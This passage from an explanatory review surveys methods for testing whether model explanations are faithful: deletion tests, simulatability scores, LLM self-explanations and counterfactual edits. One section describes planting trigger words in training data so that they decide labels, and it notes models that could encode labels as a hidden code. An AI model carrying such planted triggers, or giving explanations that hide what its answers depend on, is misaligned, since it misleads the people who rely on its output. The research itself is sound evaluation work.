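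Another test, EVAL-X, uses a separate model, trained on randomly masked texts, to predict the label from the explanation alone, so it doesn't rely on the original classifier's response to fragments. It is meant to catch select-then-predict models that use the selected words as a code, such as a full stop for positive and a comma for negative. The separate model hasn't learned the code, so its accuracy should drop sharply.

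Hsia and colleagues passed this test with a simple method. They took the classifier's predicted label and selected the words in the review that were most typical of that label in the training data. With ten words per film review, the separate model was 83.7% accurate, within the ten-point margin they allowed below the original 92.5%. With 100 words, it was 92.4% accurate. Yet the explanations used no information about the classifier except its predicted label. Many of the selected words were presumably ordinary praise or criticism, so they might also have matched the words people marked quite well.

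*From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues, 2026) argues that deletion tests are even less suitable for language models that generate text. Such a model may keep its answer because it learned the relevant facts in training, or refuse to answer because the shortened text is unusual. Its answer can also vary between runs or change when a comma is removed. The paper acknowledges that an unchanged answer may mean the explanation was unfaithful, but the test can't distinguish this from the other causes.

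### Planting a shortcut

Bastings and colleagues found a way to know the right explanation in advance: they taught the model a shortcut themselves. They added invented words to copies of real texts and set the labels according to a rule about those words. These copies made the training data 20% larger. The researchers used SST-2, longer film reviews from IMDB and Wikipedia comments labelled for toxicity, with three kinds of rule:

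- One word decides the label.
- A word decides the label only if a second invented word is also present.
- Two words decide the label by their order.

For the two-word rules, they also put one of the words into some ordinary training texts without changing the label, so that a model couldn't treat every text with an invented word as special.

They then checked that the models had learned the rules. On test texts with planted words, the models were at least 99.7% accurate, while models trained only on the original data scored 50%, the same as guessing. Accuracy on ordinary texts fell by no more than 0.6 points on average. The planted words therefore almost certainly decided the label, so a faithful method should rank them at the top.

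The table shows the share of each method's one or two top-ranked words that were planted, for SST-2. An SST-2 sentence has about 20 words, so random choices would score below 0.1. The researchers tested both BERT and an LSTM.

| Method | BERT, one word | BERT, two words | BERT, word order | LSTM, one word | LSTM, two words | LSTM, word order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient, overall size | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.51 |
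| Gradient, average | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.42 | 0.28 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| Input × gradient | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.76 | 0.92 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.29 | 0.58 | 0.31 | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| LIME | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.84 | 0.85 |

The method that works best on BERT is one of the worse ones on the LSTM for two-word rules, where it typically finds one word and misses the other. Input × gradient does well on the LSTM but badly on BERT. A method that finds a single planted word may still miss words when there are two. On the longer IMDB reviews, input × gradient found the single word every time in the LSTM but only 35% of the words under the two-word rule.

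Small technical choices matter just as much. A gradient is a list of numbers for each word, and the first two rows differ only in how they combine that list into one score. Taking the overall size works almost perfectly for BERT, while taking the average misses more than half of the planted words, probably because positive and negative numbers cancel out. For integrated gradients, the table uses a starting point of all zeros, and using a mask symbol instead raised the BERT scores to 0.71, 0.58 and 0.71. A paper that reports results only for "gradients" or "integrated gradients" therefore leaves out details that can determine whether the method works.

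Human annotations would have been misleading here. If the researchers added an invented word meaning "negative" to "A warm, funny, engaging film", a person would still mark "warm", "funny" and "engaging". The faithful explanation, the invented word, would then have a token F1 of 0, while an unfaithful method that highlighted the three adjectives would get a perfect score.

Each result in these tests comes from a single training run, and success at finding invented words in a sentence may not extend to subtler cues. Bastings and colleagues chose shortcuts that a highlight can display. Models for FEVER and MultiRC can also rely on how many words a sentence shares with the claim or answer, which highlighted words would show poorly even if the method were faithful. But a developer who suspects that particular words decide the label in a BERT sentiment classifier now has good reason to use the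 size of the gradient to highlight them. Comparing those highlights with human marks could then reveal something about the model.

### Predicting what the model will do

Another test checks whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to other inputs. The observer sees one input and the model's answer, sometimes with the explanation and sometimes without it, then predicts the model's answer to a related input. This test doesn't require anyone to mark the evidence or damage the text.

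Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, express the benefit as a share of the improvement that was possible:

$$\text{NSG} = \frac{\text{accuracy with explanation} - \text{accuracy without}}{1 - \text{accuracy without}}$$

NSG stands for normalised simulatability gain. If observers are right 80% of the time without explanations and 86% with them, they gain 6 of a possible 20 percentage points, so NSG is 0.30. A negative value means the explanations made the observers' predictions worse.

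Mayne and colleagues tested written explanations from 18 language models, using descriptions of real people or situations from seven datasets. One task was to decide whether a patient had heart disease. The related case came from the same dataset and differed in at most two features, such as age and cholesterol. Five language models, some of them also among the 18, acted as observers. NSG ranged from 11.0% to 36.5%, equivalent to 3.8 to 10.8 points of accuracy.

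Depending on the model, about 5% to 15% of explanations were highly misleading, meaning that they led all five observers to the wrong prediction. In one moral dilemma, GPT-5.2 let a car continue towards four men instead of swerving into four women. Its explanation was that the numbers were equal, so it would follow a principle of not taking active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and women, it swerved into the men. The explanation was plausible, but anyone who relied on it would have predicted that the model would let the car continue in both cases.

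Explanations can help people in this test too. In *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026), explanations made both people and language models more accurate at predicting answers to variations on yes/no questions. The gain depended heavily on who was predicting and how the researchers had varied the questions. With explanations written after the answer, a weaker language model gained an average of 31.5 points and a stronger one 15.6, because the stronger one already predicted well without help.

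The test can also be applied to highlighted text, as Hong and Roth (2026) did in *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*. They used an attribution method to find the sentence or word that most influenced a model's answer to a question about a Wikipedia passage. They then told GPT-5-mini in a plain statement that the model had relied on that sentence or word, and asked it to predict the model's answer to another question about the same passage. The table gives the percentage-point change in exactly correct predictions across three small open models.

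| Explanation | Change |
|---|---|
| Most influential sentence | +9.9 to +16.9 |
| Most influential word | −1.1 to +0.6 |
| The model's explanation after answering | +2.8 to +4.5 |
| The model's step-by-step reasoning before answering | +18.4 to +24.0 |

A single word was useless to the observer, even though the attribution method had ranked it first. So an explanation can correctly identify an influential word and still fail this test because it includes too little context. This matters for datasets with word-level evidence, such as SNLI and SST-2, although their short texts may need less context than a Wikipedia passage.

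An explanation can also pass without revealing much about the particular model. Llama's step-by-step reasoning improved predictions of its own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by an average of 18.2. Most of the benefit apparently came from information about the passage that would help predict the answers of any reasonably good model. Mayne and colleagues controlled for this by comparing a model's explanations with those of other models that had given the same answer. The model's own explanations were consistently more helpful, even when the other models were stronger, so they probably contained some information specific to that model.

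### Explanations that people can act on

Orgad and colleagues, who include ERASER's senior author Byron Wallace, propose a more practical standard, which is whether an explanation leads someone to a useful decision they wouldn't otherwise have made. A developer might remove bad training data, for example, or a doctor might overrule a prediction. For explanations given to users, this means measuring whether people make better or faster decisions and rely on the model when they should. It also means checking that the explanation doesn't change much when the input changes slightly. Such studies need human participants, and Orgad and colleagues note that in earlier work explanations did not reliably improve people's performance.

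Jacovi and Goldberg's objection still applies to this standard, since their system of highlighted commas would pass a test of users' decisions. Herrewijnen and colleagues treat usefulness as an addition to faithfulness, not a replacement, because "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon". They also argue that people should treat a language model's explanations as arguments to evaluate, rather than as literal accounts of its reasoning. These two positions are hard to reconcile unless the kind of action matters.

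In Evidence Inference, agreement with the evidence that experts marked is a sensible measure of whether a model's quotations help a medical reviewer check its answers. A quoted sentence from the trial report is useful to the reviewer if it supports the answer, whether or not the model used it. But a hospital deciding whether to trust the model on thousands of reports that nobody will check needs to know what the answers depend on, and a well-chosen quotation could give it false reassurance.

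## Language models that name their own evidence

A chat model will quote the evidence for its answer if someone asks. This requires no training on human rationales and no access to the model's internals, so it works even for closed commercial models. But the quotation may be just a good guess at what a person would mark rather than the words the answer depended on.

### From a request to a set of marked words

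*Evaluating the Reliability of Self-Explanations in Large Language Models* (Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the usual procedure with a short film review. The review begins by saying that "hints are made to the audience" that the film could be a blast, and ends "Alas, these are only hints." The researchers asked Llama 3, an open model from Meta, to reply with only a label for the review's sentiment, and it answered "negative". When they asked which phrase had influenced its assessment most, it quoted the last sentence.

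To compare the quotation with human marks, Randl and colleagues searched the review for the quotation's first occurrence. They gave those words a score of 1 and all other words a score of almost 0. This works well for whole sentences, but with single words it can find the wrong occurrence. If the model had quoted only "hints", a search that ignored capitalization would have marked the first word of the review, not the last. A model could instead copy the whole text with marks around the chosen words, but it might make copying errors in a long document.

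Searching a document for a model's quotation fails if the quotation isn't exact. In *Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning*, Karl Elbakian and Samuel Carton asked GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro for a label and a list of quotations, then looked for each quotation in the document. About 2% of MultiRC responses contained no exact quotation. On Evidence Inference, the figure was 40% for GPT-4 and 25% for Gemini. Some of these failures may have been trivial, since a single changed character prevents a match.

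The order of the two requests matters too. The quotation can influence the label if the model gives the quotation first, but not if it gives the label first. *Can Large Language Models Explain Themselves?* (2023), an early study of ChatGPT, tried both orders. In experiments by Elbakian and Carton, GPT-4 judged 89.7% of MultiRC answers correctly when it gave the label first and 86.1% when it gave the evidence first. Herrewijnen and colleagues warn that asking for an explanation can change the decision it is supposed to explain.

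Some researchers give the model the correct label and ask only for the evidence. *Extractive Fact Decomposition for Interpretable Natural Language Inference in one Forward Pass* (Popovič and Färber, 2025) used this method to produce training data cheaply, since a model can find evidence for a label it might not have predicted. The paper tested 15 models and 20 prompts on ANLI, a harder inference dataset than SNLI, and the best combination had an average overlap (IOU) of 69% with spans marked by hand. This is a good result for an automatic annotator, but it doesn't test self-explanation, because the model is justifying a label that someone else chose.

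### Agreement with people

Brandl and Eberle (2024) made one of the broadest comparisons in *Comparing zero-shot self-explanations with human rationales in multilingual text classification*, which they revised in May 2026 as *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification*. They asked four open models for a label and then for the words that supported it. On English SST-2 sentences, Cohen's kappa between the models' rationales and people's was mostly between 0.4 and 0.6. The attribution methods that Chiang and Lee applied to BERT scored 0.26 to 0.47 on a different set of SST-2 rationales, even though Chiang and Lee used a more lenient comparison.

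Agreement was lower on longer and harder texts, ranging from 0.12 to 0.48 on news articles about forced labour and from 0.12 to 0.24 on Climate-FEVER, a dataset of climate change claims paired with evidence from Wikipedia. Climate-FEVER had no word-level rationales, so Brandl and Eberle collected them. Their annotators agreed at a kappa of only 0.36, which limits how high a model can be expected to score. A score of 0.24 there is arguably closer to human performance than the same score would be on SST-2, where two trained annotators reached 0.73.

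All of these scores cover only the texts that a model classified correctly. Each model is therefore scored on a different set of texts, and a weak model may be scored mostly on easy ones.

In this part of *Evaluating Human Alignment and Model Faithfulness of LLM Rationale*, Fayyaz, Yin and colleagues (2024) gave the models the correct label so that every text could be included. They tested 300 examples each from e-SNLI and FEVER. In some conditions they also told the model how many words people had marked. The table shows some of their token F1 scores.

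| How the words were chosen | Number of words | e-SNLI | FEVER |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo, by request | Same as people | 0.525 | 0.432 |
| GPT-4 Turbo, by request | Chosen by the model | 0.514 | 0.295 |
| Llama 3 8B, by request | Same as people | 0.431 | 0.288 |
| Llama 3 8B, input × gradient | Same as people | 0.446 | 0.353 |
| At random | Same as people | 0.265 | 0.339 |

On e-SNLI, GPT-4 Turbo did almost as well when it chose how many words to select as when it was given the number. On FEVER, it scored below random selection when it chose the number, and Llama 3 scored below random selection even when given the number. This is probably because FEVER's human rationales are whole sentences, and a model asked for important words leaves out the small ones, while random selection doesn't.

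Fayyaz and colleagues then trained the open models further on the correct labels, which made them much better classifiers. For Llama 3 on e-SNLI, the F1 of the words chosen by input × gradient rose from 0.446 to 0.492, but the F1 of the words the model named on request fell from 0.431 to 0.300. Fayyaz and colleagues suggest that the model's abilities to classify and to explain work independently. Alternatively, training a model to reply with a single label may make it worse at following any other instruction, including a request for a list of words.

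Language models have matched human rationales better when asked for whole sentences or passages. In the MultiRC test by Elbakian and Carton, GPT-4's quotations had an average F1 of 0.71 when its answer was right and 0.59 when it was wrong. The BERT-to-BERT pipeline had a token F1 of 0.412 on MultiRC after training on thousands of human rationales, whereas GPT-4 saw only four worked examples. The samples differ, but the gap is large enough to suggest real progress.

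On Evidence Inference, GPT-4's evidence F1 was 0.62 when its answer was right and 0.38 when it was wrong, so poor evidence was a useful warning of a wrong answer. Gemini's evidence precision and recall were 0.63 and 0.61 when its answer was right, and 0.39 and 0.41 when it was wrong. Its published F1 for right answers is 0.83, but an average F1 can't be higher than both the average precision and the average recall if all three cover the same texts, so the precision and recall are safer to use.

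### Deleting the words the model named

Brandl and Eberle also deleted words from the texts to see whether the models' predictions changed. By this test, the self-explanations were at least as faithful as the human rationales. That is a modest standard, because human rationales often did poorly when Carton and colleagues tested them on RoBERTa.

The result also depends on the order in which words are deleted. A list of quoted words has no ranking, so Brandl and Eberle ordered the words greedily, by how much removing them affected the model. The order therefore comes from the model's behaviour, not from the explanation. If an explanation lists one word that matters and four that don't, greedy deletion removes the important word first, and the explanation looks as good as one that ranked that word first.

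Greedy ordering also favors longer selections. Suppose that each word has a one in ten chance of being decisive, and that two explanations consist of words picked at random, one with two words and the other with five. The chance that an explanation contains at least one decisive word is

$$1 - 0.9^2 = 0.19 \qquad \text{and} \qquad 1 - 0.9^5 \approx 0.41$$

With greedy deletion, the first step changes the answer 19% of the time for the shorter explanation and 41% for the longer one. With deletion in random order, it changes the answer 10% of the time for both. Brandl and Eberle also report that the effect was weaker when they removed words in random order. The comparison between self-explanations and human rationales is therefore most reliable when the two are about the same length.

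Fayyaz and colleagues, by contrast, found that the words a model named on request were less faithful than those selected by attribution methods. They also found that such tests are hard to interpret when the model classifies poorly. Before further training, the open models did little better than guessing on e-SNLI and FEVER, and some gave nearly the same answer to every text. Deleting words from the input of such a model does not change its answer, so even a perfect explanation would fail the test.

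Randl and colleagues had a similar problem. They cut film reviews down to snippets of one to three sentences and masked the words in steps of 20%. When every word was masked, Google's small Gemma 2B model always answered "negative". If it had also called the original review negative, complete masking couldn't change its answer, however good the explanation was.

In this study, the models' quotations sometimes matched the human marks exactly and sometimes didn't overlap with them at all. On the film reviews, the quotations did not correlate with attention- or gradient-based scores. Randl and colleagues suggest that quotations do reasonably well on deletion tests because the models imitate what people would say, and people are fairly good at picking words that matter. In *Mind the Gap*, Randl, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2025) extended the work to models of up to 70 billion parameters and a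 third task. They conclude that quoted explanations are plausible but not faithful, and call them the model's "guess" at an explanation, based on its training data.

Brandl and Eberle's results are consistent with this, because a model can guess correctly. The shortcuts that Bastings and colleagues planted would make a better test, since a model that only imitated people's choice of evidence would not quote the invented words.

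### Editing a text to reverse the answer

A model can also explain its answer by rewriting the text so that the answer would change. If a model called a film review negative because of the word "dull", replacing "dull" with "gripping" should make it answer "positive". In *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs*, Kalyvas, Filandrianos and colleagues tested this in September 2026 on ten open models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 1 billion to 72 billion parameters. They used the film reviews and e-SNLI pairs from ERASER's test sets, with e-SNLI reduced to a yes/no question about entailment.

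Each model classified a text, edited it as little as possible to reverse the label, and then classified the edited version. Kalyvas and colleagues measured faithfulness as the share of edits that changed the model's answer. To measure agreement with people, they checked how many of the edits fell on words that annotators had marked:

$$\text{ESMP} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP}$$

Evidence-supported modification precision (ESMP) is $TP/(TP+FP)$, where $TP$ is the number of edits inside the human rationale and $FP$ is the number outside it. Higher scores are better. If a model changes four words and annotators had marked three of them, ESMP is 0.75. Leaving marked words unchanged doesn't lower the score, because the aim is to make few changes.

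The table compares the smallest and largest models in each family, averaged over three ways of prompting.

| Texts | Family | Answer changed, smallest | Answer changed, largest | ESMP, smallest | ESMP, largest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | Llama | 4.2% | 89.3% | 0.334 | 0.500 |
| Film reviews | Qwen | 12.4% | 87.3% | 0.298 | 0.585 |
| e-SNLI | Llama | 19.8% | 88.5% | 0.257 | 0.505 |
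| e-SNLI | Qwen | 51.4% | 93.6% | 0.341 | 0.498 |

Across all models, datasets and prompts, model size had a rank correlation of 0.87 with the rate of changed answers and 0.78 with ESMP. Kalyvas and colleagues infer that larger models are better at finding the evidence behind their own decisions. But much of the improvement may come from being able to do the task at all. On film reviews, Llama's rate of changed answers rose from 4% with 1 billion parameters to 90% with 8 billion, and was 89% with 70 billion. The 1-billion-parameter model was probably failing to write usable edits.

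A changed answer shows that the edit was enough to reverse the prediction, but not that the original words caused the original prediction. A model could add strong praise to a negative review and get a positive label without changing what had made it answer "negative". The edits generally stayed close to the original texts, which limits this problem. Even with the largest models, though, roughly half of the edits fell outside the evidence marked by human annotators.

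The e-SNLI agreement scores are also harder to interpret because the models could edit only one of the two sentences. If that sentence was the premise, no edit to a neutral pair could count as correct, since the e-SNLI rules allowed no premise highlights for such pairs. It's hard to tell which sentence the models edited, because in the sample prompts the model gets the inference backwards, accepting that "An animal is running outside" implies that a dog is chasing a ball.

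### Asking for the reasons first

Kalyvas and colleagues compared three ways of asking for the edit. In the basic version, they gave the model the text and its predicted label in a new conversation. In the second, the model continued the conversation in which it had made the prediction. In the third, it first listed the words that had caused the label and could then change only those words. The table gives averages calculated from their published results.

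| Prompt | Answer changed, all models | Answer changed, Qwen with 14 billion or more | ESMP, all models |
|---|---|---|---|
| New conversation | 62% | 90% | 0.40 |
| Same conversation | 65% | 91% | 0.43 |
| List the reasons first | 63% | 84% | 0.46 |

Asking for the reasons first gave the highest ESMP in 15 of 20 combinations of model and dataset. Kalyvas and colleagues report that it also lowered faithfulness. They conclude that asking this way can make an explanation look more human without making it a better account of the model's decision.

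The published numbers support a narrower version of this finding. Listing reasons first led to fewer changed answers than continuing the conversation in 13 of the 20 combinations, but to more changed answers than the basic prompt in 11 of the 20. The three largest Qwen models showed the clearest loss, doing worse with the list than with either of the other prompts on both datasets.

The restriction to listed words could explain much of that loss. A long film review may contain a dozen criticisms, and a model that lists four of them can't reverse the rest. In an e-SNLI sentence, a short list can cover almost everything that matters. This fits the results for the three largest Qwen models. Compared with the basic prompt, the list lowered their rate of changed answers by nine points on film reviews but only two on e-SNLI. The listed words may well have influenced the prediction without being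 the whole reason for it.

Because some edits don't change the model's answer, *Mind the Gap* proposes generating several and keeping one that does. If each attempt has a 40% chance of changing the answer and the attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed 92% of the time. Randl and colleagues found this 16 times faster on average than SHAP. The user then knows that the chosen edit changes the model's answer, but can't tell whether a quotation affects the answer just by reading it.

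### Newer models and public answers

No published study appears to compare the self-explanations of the strongest 2026 models with human rationales on any of the six datasets. The results for GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro are several model generations old, and the newest models that Kalyvas and colleagues tested date from 2024.

Some recent work comes close to having language models name their own evidence. *Jevidence* (2026) describes a method for ranking parts of a document as evidence for a model's decision, tested with models including Google's Gemma 4 and Alibaba's Qwen3.6. One of its measures counts a ranking as successful if any of the top few parts matches a human annotation. This is much more lenient than token F1, since a method can pass by finding one of five relevant passages. *User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) has GPT-4o and Qwen3-235B rank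 sentences so that readers get enough evidence quickly without reading the same point twice. A model that did this perfectly would have low recall against exhaustive human annotations, which include every repetition.

Another problem with testing the newest models on these datasets is that they may have seen the answers. SNLI's labels have been public for about a decade, the e-SNLI highlights since 2018 and ERASER's test answers since 2020. A model that quotes the words annotators marked may have found the evidence in the text or memorized it during training.

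Evidence of such memorization is mixed. *MorphNLI* (2025), which presents a step-by-step method for natural language inference, describes pairs that GPT-4o wrongly labelled as contradictions and then explained incorrectly. The researchers think SNLI had probably leaked into GPT-4o's training data and that the model had learned a quirk of the dataset. In *Biases in Large Language Model-Elicited Text* (2025), language models wrote new hypotheses for SNLI premises. These shared few words with the original hypotheses, so the models were evidently not copying SNLI word for word.

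A model that has seen a benchmark in training can benefit without remembering particular examples. It could learn from e-SNLI that annotators highlight only the hypothesis in neutral pairs, and apply that rule to pairs it has never seen. Its agreement with the annotators would rise because it had learned their instructions, even if it was no better at identifying evidence. A search for copied text wouldn't detect this.

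Collecting new annotations is a better safeguard against memorization. Brandl and Eberle collected the Climate-FEVER rationales themselves, so the models they tested had probably never seen them, though the claims and labels were already public. The models agreed with the human rationales least on that dataset, which is consistent with memorization having helped them on the others. A simpler explanation is that the human annotators often disagreed with each other.

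Another check is to remove the human-marked evidence and see whether the model still answers correctly. When Elbakian and Carton did this on MultiRC, GPT-4's accuracy fell from 89% to 66%, not far above the 57% it would get on the test set by rejecting every answer, so it had not memorized most of the labels. On Evidence Inference, accuracy fell only from 81% to 72%. They also looked at 50 cases in which GPT-4 had missed most of the marked evidence, and in 38 of them it answered correctly both with and without that evidence. They take this to mean that the reports contained other usable evidence. ERASER's exhaustive marks support that reading, but GPT-4 could also have memorized some of the trials.
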